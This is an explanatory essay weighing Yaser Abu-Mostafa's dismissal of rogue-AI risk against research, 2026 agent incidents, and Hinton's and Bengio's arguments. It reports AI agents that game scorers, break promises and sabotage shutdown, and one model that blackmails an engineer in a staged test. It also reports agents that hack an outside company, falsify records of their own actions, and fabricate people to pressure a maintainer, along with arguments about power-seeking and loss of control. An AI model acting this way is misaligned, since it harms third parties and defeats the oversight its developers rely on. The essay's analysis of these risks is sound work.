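# Yaser Abu-Mostafa on whether fears of dangerous or rogue AI are warranted

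## What has Yaser Abu-Mostafa said about dangerous AI, and did ChatGPT change it?

Yaser Abu-Mostafa is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Caltech and a co-founder of NeurIPS, the largest conference in AI research. He thinks AI systems have no intentions of their own, good or bad. He worries more about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, than about rogue AI, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and causes serious harm.

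Abu-Mostafa planned a public lecture on AI hype before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and gave it six months after the release. Nothing he has said since shows a change of mind. But the record is small. It consists of the lecture, a Q&A that Caltech's editors made from it, one interview, and a few quotations in Caltech publications.

### His standing in the field

Abu-Mostafa earned his doctorate at Caltech in 1983, joined the faculty that year and has been a full professor since 1994, according to his official Caltech profile, *Yaser S. Abu-Mostafa*. AI was out of favour when he started. He told Fesenmaier in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* that nobody admitted to working on it, because it "had promised much and delivered little." He has already seen inflated expectations of AI collapse once, which may partly explain his interest in hype, although he does not draw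 the connection himself.

The revival came partly from a Caltech colleague, John Hopfield, who in 1982 published a mathematical model of a network of artificial neurons that could store and recall patterns. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Abu-Mostafa did theoretical research on Hopfield's networks in the 1980s, as Caltech Magazine's *The Many Facets of AI* (2025) recounts, and he organised a workshop of 75 people on the model. The meetings grew, and in November 1987 he and his Caltech colleague Ed Posner held the first NeurIPS in Denver, with about 600 scientists. Abu-Mostafa chose the papers as program chair and was strict enough to allow himself only a poster. In December 2024 the conference drew more than 16,000 people in person.

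Many people know him as a teacher. His textbook *Learning from Data* came out in 2012, and his online machine learning course has had more than eight million views, according to his Caltech homepage. Both cover learning theory, the mathematics of when a system trained on examples will do well on new ones. His current research is medical. He works on an ultrasound device that measures blood pressure without needing calibration by a cuff, on detecting heart failure from video of patients sniffing, and on finding tiny blood clots before they cause a stroke.

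So he speaks with authority on how these systems learn, but he has less claim to special knowledge of how large language models behave once people give them tools and tasks. He does not list AI safety among his research areas, and his projects are on very different topics.

### How a neural network learns from examples

His main argument about rogue AI depends on how neural networks learn. A neural network is a program made of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it. Programmers start with more or less random weights and let an algorithm adjust them, rather than writing rules for recognising a face or finishing a sentence.

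Take a network with a single connection. The training example is an input of 2 for which the right answer is 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low by 4. The algorithm works out how the squared error would change if the weight moved slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

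With a step size of 0.05, the first step raises the weight from 1 to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step raises them to 2.28 and 4.56. After enough steps, the weight settles close to 3 and the output close to 6.

A modern network does this with billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples. A face-recognition system learns from labelled photographs, while a language model like the one behind ChatGPT learns from passages of text, where the right answer at each point is the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the system tries responses or actions and the algorithm adjusts it to favour those that score well.

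Hopfield's algorithm instead set the network's weights so that each stored picture corresponded to a state of low "energy", a quantity he borrowed from the physics of magnetism. Given a blurred picture of a spider, the network changed its units' activity step by step until it settled, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, into the nearest low-energy state, which was the clean picture.

A network is trained to perform well on cases that were not among its examples. Classical learning theory suggests that a network with far more weights than examples could memorise the examples and fail on anything new, but large networks mostly do not fail this way. In *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a Caltech Science Exchange explainer for the general public, Abu-Mostafa says that the data a network learns from is, mathematically, "insufficient for the level of performance that it attains."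 He knows how the weights change, but he considers it an open scientific question why the result works so well.

### His statements, in order of date

The earliest item is the abstract for an online talk, "Artificial Intelligence: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", which Abu-Mostafa was due to give on 9 February 2022 in the Watson Lectures, Caltech's series for the public. Caltech cancelled the event and said it would reschedule. According to the abstract in Caltech's *Watson Lecture* (2022), he would describe the scientific journey of AI since the 1980s, then put the hype around it, "both positive and negative," in scientific perspective. The abstract's example of AI's power is that it beats humans at some of their own games. It does not mention extinction, misuse or law. The abstract is in the third person, so the wording may be his or a publicist's.

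He gave the lecture on 24 May 2023. The new abstract, in Caltech's *Watson Lecture* (2023), opens with ChatGPT's effect on public perception and places the truth somewhere between "AI will kill us all" and "AI will solve all our problems." It says science can help separate the realistic from the speculative and so guide planning, legislation and investment. Caltech's announcement, *Watson Lecture on May 24*, quotes Abu-Mostafa directly. He wanted his audience to come away with a realistic idea of what AI has done and can do, what people fear, and "what we are unjustifiably afraid of." He also said that humans are "still the intelligent entity" and that people should think of AI as collaboration, since it takes over routine tasks. According to his homepage, the lecture was the most watched Watson Lecture of the centennial season. His Caltech page for the video has the full 64 minutes but no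 transcript, and no transcript seems to exist elsewhere.

Most of the quotable material from the lecture therefore comes from Caltech Science Exchange's *Ask a Caltech Expert*, an undated Q&A that Caltech's editors adapted from it and say they edited for clarity and length. This is the fullest statement of his position. Asked whether he worries about AI going rogue, he replies that "AI has no intentions—no good intentions, no bad intentions," and that it learns what people teach it. He calls misuse "a more immediate and practical concern," and gives autonomous weapons, surveillance and misinformation as examples. He proposes heavier penalties for criminals who use AI, and he opposes a moratorium on AI development because he thinks only the well-meaning would obey it.

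An editor probably helped word the Q&A, which has two quite different styles. Some lines clearly sound like someone speaking to an audience, such as the "period" with which Abu-Mostafa ends his remark on learning, or "the good guys" and "the bad guys" in his answer on a moratorium. Others are in institutional prose that people rarely use in lectures, such as the one about a threat whose understanding "requires a nuanced consideration" of what AI is and might become.

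The difference matters because one of the most testable claims in the Q&A, that AI systems cannot on their own access or control the resources that go into building them, is in the institutional style. Readers can hold Abu-Mostafa firmly to the short spoken lines, but they should be more careful about treating this claim as his exact wording, even though it appeared under his name. The claim is also limited to the present, since the answer is about AI "as it exists today", and the Q&A has much less on what future systems might do.

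An outside viewer's notes on the recording partly corroborate the Q&A. *AI*, a personal web page by subsid last modified in February 2026, reports Abu-Mostafa's view that AI has capability "but no intrinsic desires" and that the real concerns are misinformation, job displacement and crime. The notes also record his proposal on penalties. They mix the lecture with the viewer's own ideas, so they are weak evidence for any particular phrase, but they match the editors' account of his position on intentions, misuse and crime. They don't mention a moratorium, and they give job losses more prominence than the Q&A, which mentions employment only among the things that regulation should address.

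*Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a Caltech Science Exchange explainer, quotes Abu-Mostafa directly, and the quotations sound like him, but it is unclear when he said them. He grants that researchers will study even an unlikely catastrophe such as AI turning on humans, but says, "I don't see this as a threat." He expects AI to bring "hacking on steroids" to cybersecurity and calls the technology "ripe for misuse given the wrong agent," where "agent" evidently means a person. Elsewhere, the explainer's writers describe GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the most advanced model of its kind outside private hands. That was out of date by the spring of 2023, yet the same text refers to European legislation of late 2023, so someone must have updated only parts of it. No earlier copy has turned up to show when his remarks first appeared, so they could date from before ChatGPT or from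 a year after it.

The July 2024 interview contributes less than its headline topics suggest. *Machine learning expert Yaser Abu-Mostafa is really excited about decoding the DNA* (Daniel, 2024) quotes him directly in one sentence, about the prospect that AI will solve the mysteries of DNA. The interviewer, Emmanuel Daniel, who founded the financial publication The Asian Banker, paraphrases the rest, including Abu-Mostafa's view that AI's achievements are impressive but fall short of human-like intelligence. The line "AI remains a simulation, not intelligence" is one of Daniel's bullet points, not a quotation from Abu-Mostafa. Even if he did say it, it would not settle much about danger, since a system could do harm without human-like intelligence. *Yaser Abu-Mostafa* (Daniel, 2025) is a second version of the same interview, dated 5 February 2025. It adds his description of data as the "lifeblood"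 of AI but nothing on rogue systems or misuse.

Abu-Mostafa made two later remarks in Caltech publications. In *Beyond Buzzwords*, a late 2024 article on AI research at the university, he says that AI's practical success has gone beyond imagination while understanding of its fundamentals is "lagging horrendously." In Fesenmaier's history of NeurIPS, which must date from 2025 because it refers to the December 2024 conference as "last December", he says that AI is now "either an exciting word or a scary word." He adds, without saying what the scary part is, that AI researchers are responsible for making sure it "is eliminated or at least mitigated."

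### Did ChatGPT change his view?

The best evidence that Abu-Mostafa's view stayed consistent is his lecture, which had the same title in February 2022 and May 2023. Each time, the abstract was about correcting exaggeration in both directions. At least nine months before ChatGPT existed, he was ready to tell the public that some of the alarm about AI was hype, so he did not take up that theme in reaction to the chatbot or the warnings that followed it.

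The fears he addressed became more specific between 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 abstract, the negative hype has no particular subject. By 2023, it is the fear that AI will kill everyone, and legislation is now among the things that a scientific view of AI should inform. His proposal on criminal penalties and his case against a moratorium do not appear in the earlier material. The most likely explanation is that the public debate had changed. Few people outside specialist circles were asking about extinction or pauses in early 2022. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, so a lecturer on AI that May could expect to hear about both.

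This is an inference from a short abstract, and its few sentences about hype don't show what he thought about extinction in 2022, or whether he thought about it much. The undated quotations in the explainer could help if we knew when he gave them. If they date from the GPT-3 period, he had already dismissed the idea of AI turning on humans, and warned of AI-assisted hacking, before ChatGPT came out. If they date from late 2023, they only repeat the lecture.

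The 2025 remark differs in tone from the 2023 lecture. In the lecture he stressed fears that people had no good reason to hold, and two years later he told his own profession that it had a duty to deal with the frightening side of AI. This need not mean he changed his mind, since someone who thinks the danger lies in misuse could consistently say both things. He gave no sign of having moved closer to those who fear rogue AI.

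He also made the remark before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) acted against their developers' wishes. Web and news searches turn up no comment from him on those incidents.

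## Do his reasons for discounting rogue AI hold?

Abu-Mostafa's reasons mostly do not hold. He may well be right that AI systems bear nobody ill will, but they can do serious harm without it. AI also learns things that nobody meant to teach it, and in July 2026 AI agents hacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

He gives his reasons in a few paragraphs of the Caltech Science Exchange Q&A. They come down to three claims:

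- AI has no consciousness, desires or intentions.
- AI learns what people teach it, "period."
- AI systems cannot by themselves get hold of the data, computers and infrastructure that they depend on.

Abu-Mostafa's reasons form an argument, though the Q&A does not set them out formally. A rogue system would need both a drive to act against people and the means to do so. He says AI has no drives of its own, training cannot give it any that people did not put there, and in any case it lacks access to the resources it would need. If he is right about either drives or resources, the other hardly matters, so critics have to show that he is wrong about both.

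The claims about intentions and resources describe present AI, so they are weak evidence about later systems unless something about the way people build AI will keep them true. Only his claim that "it learns what you teach it" could give a reason to expect that, because it is about learning in general, so his case about future AI depends mostly on it. He may have more to say than the Q&A includes. Caltech's *Explaining the science of AI in plain language, and demystifying the hype* offers the lecture's passage on rogue AI as a separate six-minute clip, which is probably about three times as long as the edited answer.

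### Harm without intentions

"Intention" can mean a felt attitude, such as resentment or greed, or only that a system picks actions that lead to some outcome. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent, but it will sacrifice its queen if that leads to checkmate, so it helps to treat it as trying to win when playing against it.

An AI that pursues a goal nobody asked for can cause harm and act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, whether or not it feels anything. The Caltech Science Exchange explainer on trusting AI gives an example. If engineers reward a robot for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it never finds one. The robot would do this because the engineers rewarded the wrong thing, not because it had a grudge against its owners.

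His point about intentions is a fair criticism of some AI safety research. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and self-preservation in AI read more into the behaviour than the evidence supports. The same behaviour could come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task, or a real internal goal. In one case they discuss, researchers reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Other researchers later traced much of this to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

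That is a good reason to doubt that the models wanted to survive. It is less reassuring about shutdown, because a system that blocks its off switch to finish a job is still running after someone has tried to stop it. Staying on for the sake of a task is an instrumental goal, and such goals are central to Hinton's and Bengio's worries. The explanation matters more for choosing a fix, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may not change a stable goal.

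### What learning theory guarantees

The claim "It learns what you teach it" would be very reassuring if it meant that the system learns what the teacher had in mind, but learning theory does not support that. If "what you teach it" instead covers everything in the examples and the scoring, including patterns the teacher never noticed, the claim is close to true by definition and offers no reassurance.

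A basic result in the theory, which Abu-Mostafa himself teaches, limits how far a system's record on its training examples can mislead:

P[|E_in − E_out| > ε] ≤ 2M·exp(−2ε²N)

Here E_in is the share of training examples that the learned rule gets wrong, and E_out is the share of new cases that it would get wrong. N is the number of training examples, M is the number of candidate rules the learner chooses among, and ε is the largest tolerable gap between the two error rates. P is the probability that a random draw of training examples produces a gap larger than ε.

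Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 100 candidate rules and a tolerable gap of 0.02. Then 2ε²N is 8, exp(−8) is about 0.000335, and multiplying by 200 gives about 0.067. So there is at least a 93% chance that the rule's error rate on new cases is within two percentage points of its error rate in training.

But the new cases must come from the training distribution, the range of situations that supplied the examples. Suppose, in an invented example that is not from Abu-Mostafa's course, that a learner has to choose between two rules, "do the task" and "get a high score from the grader", where the grader is the program that scores its work. In training, the grader always rewards work done properly, so the rules agree on all 10,000 examples and both have an error rate of zero. After release, people use the system for some jobs that the grader would have scored wrongly, and the rules call for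 different actions in 5% of cases. A system that learned to do the task gets these cases right, but one that learned to get a high score gets them wrong.

The bound does not show which rule the system learned. If the training distribution had contained such cases at that rate, about 500 of the 10,000 examples would have been of this kind and would have exposed the difference. More examples of the old kind do not help. A million would make the bound far tighter, but both rules would still have perfect scores.

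Real systems have made this sort of mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Abu-Mostafa's Caltech colleague Yisong Yue makes the same point in the Caltech Science Exchange explainer. Yue says that a system trained on daytime pictures of North American birds learns to recognise North American birds in daylight, and that engineers struggle to control which patterns a system learns.

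For large neural networks, this bound is useless even inside the training distribution. With the numbers above, it passes 1 at about 1,500 candidate rules and so guarantees nothing beyond that point, and a modern network can represent vastly more rules. Theorists have subtler ways of counting rules, but the classical ones still guarantee much worse performance than networks achieve. Abu-Mostafa admits in the Caltech Science Exchange explainer that science cannot yet explain this gap. That also weakens his "period", because without a theory of why networks do so well on new cases, nobody can be sure what else they have learned.

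### Two experiments on what models learn

In February 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported an accidental finding. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT, by training it further on a small specialised dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, and nothing in it labelled the code as insecure.

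The model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised the Nazis, and when a researcher wrote that they were fed up with their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers then reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it, so the extra training alone was not the cause. Reinforcement learning produced it too, when the only signal was a score from a grader that scored wrong answers higher. About 200 harmless examples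 were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

The model did learn from what people gave it, and better data fixed it, as someone defending Abu-Mostafa could point out. But someone first has to notice the problem, and a developer who checked only the model's code would have had no reason to ask it about husbands.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on two harmless but odd datasets, one expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other scatological. The judge classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the model's coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o, but they suggest that some apparent malice is a side effect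 of any unusual fine-tuning. This supports Abu-Mostafa's argument about intentions but weakens his argument about teaching, because someone who trains a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences is not trying to make it dangerous.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a close real counterpart to the choice between doing the task and pleasing the grader. They looked for reward-seeking in versions of o3, an OpenAI model. A model that tries to do the task and one that tries to please the grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so just watching the model would not have told them much. They therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader.

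They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI acting on them. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task.

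The researchers did this with versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

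The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause the behavior. It mostly kept its promise only after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, while its choices among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed little.

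This result comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fake documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. Safety training might also have reduced the effect, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would reliably remove the effect, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards can score full marks in safety training too. I put less weight on the exact percentages than on the direction of change, which is the opposite of what a developer would expect from "it learns what you teach it".

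### Access to computers and people

The claim about resources was reasonable in May 2023. ChatGPT mostly produced text for people to read, and training a large model took, and still takes, data centres, engineers and a lot of money. By 2026 developers were running agents that could write and execute code and use networks.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined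 in anyway.

Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. Within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the work. But they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

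Abu-Mostafa has a point about hostility. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. But they still hacked a real company. This wasn't misuse either, because no person had deliberately used them to hack it, whoever turns out to be legally responsible.

The Q&A counts human oversight among the constraints on AI, and the agents also worked against it. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to read the material. They did not examine a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which comes even closer to what the Q&A said AI systems could not do.

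The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the scope of the test 19 times, in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

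People at AISI had made this easier. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and they had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI does not think the set-up explains everything, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway.

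The agent may also have mistaken its targets for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a simple mistake about what was real cannot explain all of its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

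A narrower version of Abu-Mostafa's claim holds. These agents depended on computers that people ran, and AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert. Training a new frontier model would still take far more computing power than any of them obtained. But an agent can do damage without its own data centre if it has a connection to other people's computers, which developers provide because many useful tasks require it. AISI reports that in several of the UK cases the agents came close to succeeding, and that alert people rather than a technical safeguard stopped them.

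## Where do Hinton and Bengio disagree with him?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI systems may become smarter than people, pursue goals that nobody gave them and escape human control, possibly within a few decades. Abu-Mostafa does not see this as a threat. The three men disagree much less about misuse, which worries them all.

Searches turn up no debate or correspondence between Abu-Mostafa and either man, and he mentions neither in his Q&A, so any comparison has to rely on their published positions. Hinton's and Bengio's views are not independent. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, and Hinton commented on a draft of the essay in which Bengio made his case.

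### Bengio's argument

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, published that essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, in 2023, the year of Abu-Mostafa's lecture. He calls an AI "potentially rogue" if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would fall far short of that level of harm. But the definition also covers a machine that kills millions because its owner told it to, since an AI doesn't have to disobey anyone to meet it.

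Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would overtake people, because it can read far faster, copy itself and pool what the copies learn. Hinton gives rough numbers for this last advantage in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He says a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits at a time.

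Bengio argues that if both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans in every area) that pursues goals, as weaker systems trained with reinforcement learning already do. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. So somebody could build a rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

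Bengio argues that this harm could happen, but he grants that it may never come, and he gives no probability for it in the essay. He also says that the step about goals mostly follows from his definitions, so a critic would do better to question whether machines will overtake people, or whether alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its developers and users intend) is as hard as he thinks.

He describes several ways AI could go wrong. The fastest is for someone to build a rogue AI on purpose. People who want to kill on a huge scale are rare and usually lack the means, but a public recipe could give them the means. ChatGPT's safety restrictions did not reassure him, since users had found ways around them within months.

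Abu-Mostafa treats misuse and rogue AI as alternatives and says misuse is the one to worry about. In this scenario they are the same event, because a person misuses AI by setting loose a system that nobody can then stop. Even if AI has no intentions, as Abu-Mostafa argues, the person supplies the intention. If Bengio is right, anyone who worries about misuse also has reason to worry about rogue AI, at least once such systems become possible.

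The other routes don't require anyone to intend harm. People may specify a goal badly. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. An AI with a harmless goal might also pursue a destructive instrumental goal, such as turning most of the planet into computing hardware to achieve its original goal more effectively.

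Or the AI might find a way to cheat on its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain and eventually starves. Such an AI might do anything to keep the reward coming, including stopping people from cutting it off. This would be an extreme form of the reward-seeking that researchers have since measured in OpenAI's o3. Bengio also compares AI to companies told to maximise profit within the law, which look for loopholes and lobby to change the law.

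Finally, he expects competition to make all this more likely, because companies and armies will tend to copy the most powerful systems, which may also be the most autonomous. Hinton has made a similar point about the race between AI companies.

### Bengio's position since 2025

In the 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that highly dangerous systems beyond human control "do not currently exist" and that language models had little or no agency. His view of that year's AI was therefore close to Abu-Mostafa's.

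Bengio no longer talks that way. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) calls the year's cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he writes that one thing that troubles him about the agents is that they worked together "toward goals nobody had specified."

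Bengio is also working on a technical answer. The essay argued that the safest AI would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that is safe and trustworthy. The Korea Times reports that Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million.

ChatGPT changed Bengio's view but seems not to have changed Abu-Mostafa's. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he admits that he used to play down colleagues' warnings. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, which he now calls motivated reasoning. His candid account of his own mistake is not evidence that researchers who still disagree with him are making the same one.

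### Hinton on instrumental goals and control

In the July 2025 interview, Hinton says an agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, such as getting to an airport in order to travel from Switzerland to North America. He argues that a capable agent will see reasons to want more power, because power helps with almost any goal. Even without a built-in survival instinct, it can work out that it needs to stay switched on to finish the job.

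Hinton gave this explanation when the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, raised the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that AI would turn against people only if they designed bad intentions into it. This is the closest Hinton has come on record to answering Abu-Mostafa. Earlier in the interview, when Thompson asked what worried him most about current language models, Hinton described one that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. "It wasn't trained to do that," he said. But the blackmail happened in a staged test, so the model may have been playing a role that the scenario suggested. The test is better evidence that a model can come up with such a plan than that models generally want to survive.

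Hinton's argument also applies to an AI that understands its orders. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his version of the climate example. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live better. Hinton still worries about the smart one, because it could understand what people want without caring about it. He thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control simply because that is how to get things done.

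By August 2026 he was applying the argument to real incidents. According to Egan, in *Godfather of AI*, he expects smarter systems to have "more and more complex intentions" and to get better at escaping control. He doesn't believe people can contain them just by outthinking them. He would prefer to make AI care about people more than about itself, and thinks this may be possible because people are still in control.

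The argument has a gap, because power may be useful for almost any goal without every agent trying to get it. An agent with a short task has little to gain from more power and risks being caught and shut down if it seeks it. Developers may also be able to train agents to respect limits. Hinton has shown that the incentive to seek power will keep coming up, and that training has to overcome it more reliably as systems get smarter.

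Hinton and Abu-Mostafa also disagree about consciousness, but this matters less to whether AI is dangerous. Abu-Mostafa says in his Q&A that AI has none. Hinton thinks most people are far too confident about this when they don't understand what consciousness is, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about his October interview with the Guardian. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), Lichtenberg quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who disagrees with Hinton, as saying that researchers are creating "interactive fiction". Lichtenberg also suggests that much of the urgency goes away if Hinton is wrong, but it doesn't, because an agent can seek power as a step towards a goal without experiencing anything.

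### Future systems and goals nobody taught

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Abu-Mostafa and Bengio address different questions. Abu-Mostafa's Q&A is mostly about the AI of 2023, while Bengio's essay of that year is about machines that did not yet exist, so both could be right. Abu-Mostafa hasn't said publicly why later systems would stay within the same limits.

They disagree more directly about whether AI can acquire goals that nobody taught it. Even if AI learned only what people teach it, Hinton's argument would still hold. Someone who wants to cross the Atlantic and knows how planes work can figure out that they need to get to an airport, without being taught to want that. In the same way, an AI taught only to pursue goals well and to understand how the world works could conclude for itself that an off switch is in its way.

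### How to act on a small probability

Abu-Mostafa has come close to making the argument that people worried about extinction usually make. He told Caltech Science Exchange that people will study the possibility of AI turning on humans, even if it is unlikely, "because the downside is huge." But he added, "I don't see this as a threat," without putting a number on the risk.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive:

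expected deaths = 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

At one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000. So someone who wants to dismiss the risk has to argue that its probability is far below 1%, or give a reason to reject this way of counting.

One common reason is that when the stakes are enormous, even a tiny probability outweighs every other consideration. That is a serious problem for people who also count the future generations who would never be born. It matters much less here, because a one-in-a-billion chance of eight billion deaths amounts to only eight expected deaths.

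A better objection is that the probability itself has no tested basis. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction from which to estimate that risk. 凤凰网 reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure came from neither science nor research.

Hinton's statements partly support Huang. In July 2025 he accepted a figure of about 20% for the chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years, but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings." In another 2025 interview, TechSpot reports, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking control, an outcome people might survive. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported the same range as Hinton's estimate for extinction within 30 years, and in August Egan gave it with no deadline. Hinton'sاستimate stayed the same while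 the event and the deadline changed, so it reflects his level of alarm more than a calculation.

Hinton's forecasting record is mixed too. In 2016 he predicted that AI would interpret most medical images within about five years, and he now says his timing was off by about a factor of three.

Hinton replied to Huang that he isn't making a prediction. He wants people to understand that the risk is serious, and he points out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. In a BBC interview that September, covered in Chinese by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate and that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. But he also said that nobody knows how to work out the chance, which makes it hard to see how he can rule out 1%.

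But the lack of a tested basis also counts against anyone who is confident that the risk is close to zero, since that is an estimate too. Abu-Mostafa says he bases his view on "knowing the signs that I know", but other people who know neural networks well have come to different conclusions. They include John Hopfield, whose networks Abu-Mostafa studied in the 1980s. According to a photo caption in Lichtenberg's article, Hopfield, like Hinton, has warned that their discoveries carry profound risks to society and humanity, though it's unclear from the caption whether he meant rogue AI.

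Someone could accept Hinton's fears and still share Abu-Mostafa's doubts about a moratorium, because the case for a policy depends on how much it would lower the risk. Cutting a 1% risk to 0.9% would save an expected eight million lives, but an expensive measure that left it at 1% would save nobody.

### What all three share

Bengio lists misuse first among three global threats, ahead of power concentration and loss of control, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026. Hinton worries that leaders such as Vladimir Putin will give AI harmful goals. He also wants companies that make genetic or chemical sequences to order to check whether those sequences are dangerous. Abu-Mostafa would have little reason to object to any of this. But he ranks misuse above rogue AI, while Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that worrying about one kind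 of harm doesn't have to mean neglecting another, and he wants regulation to cover them all.

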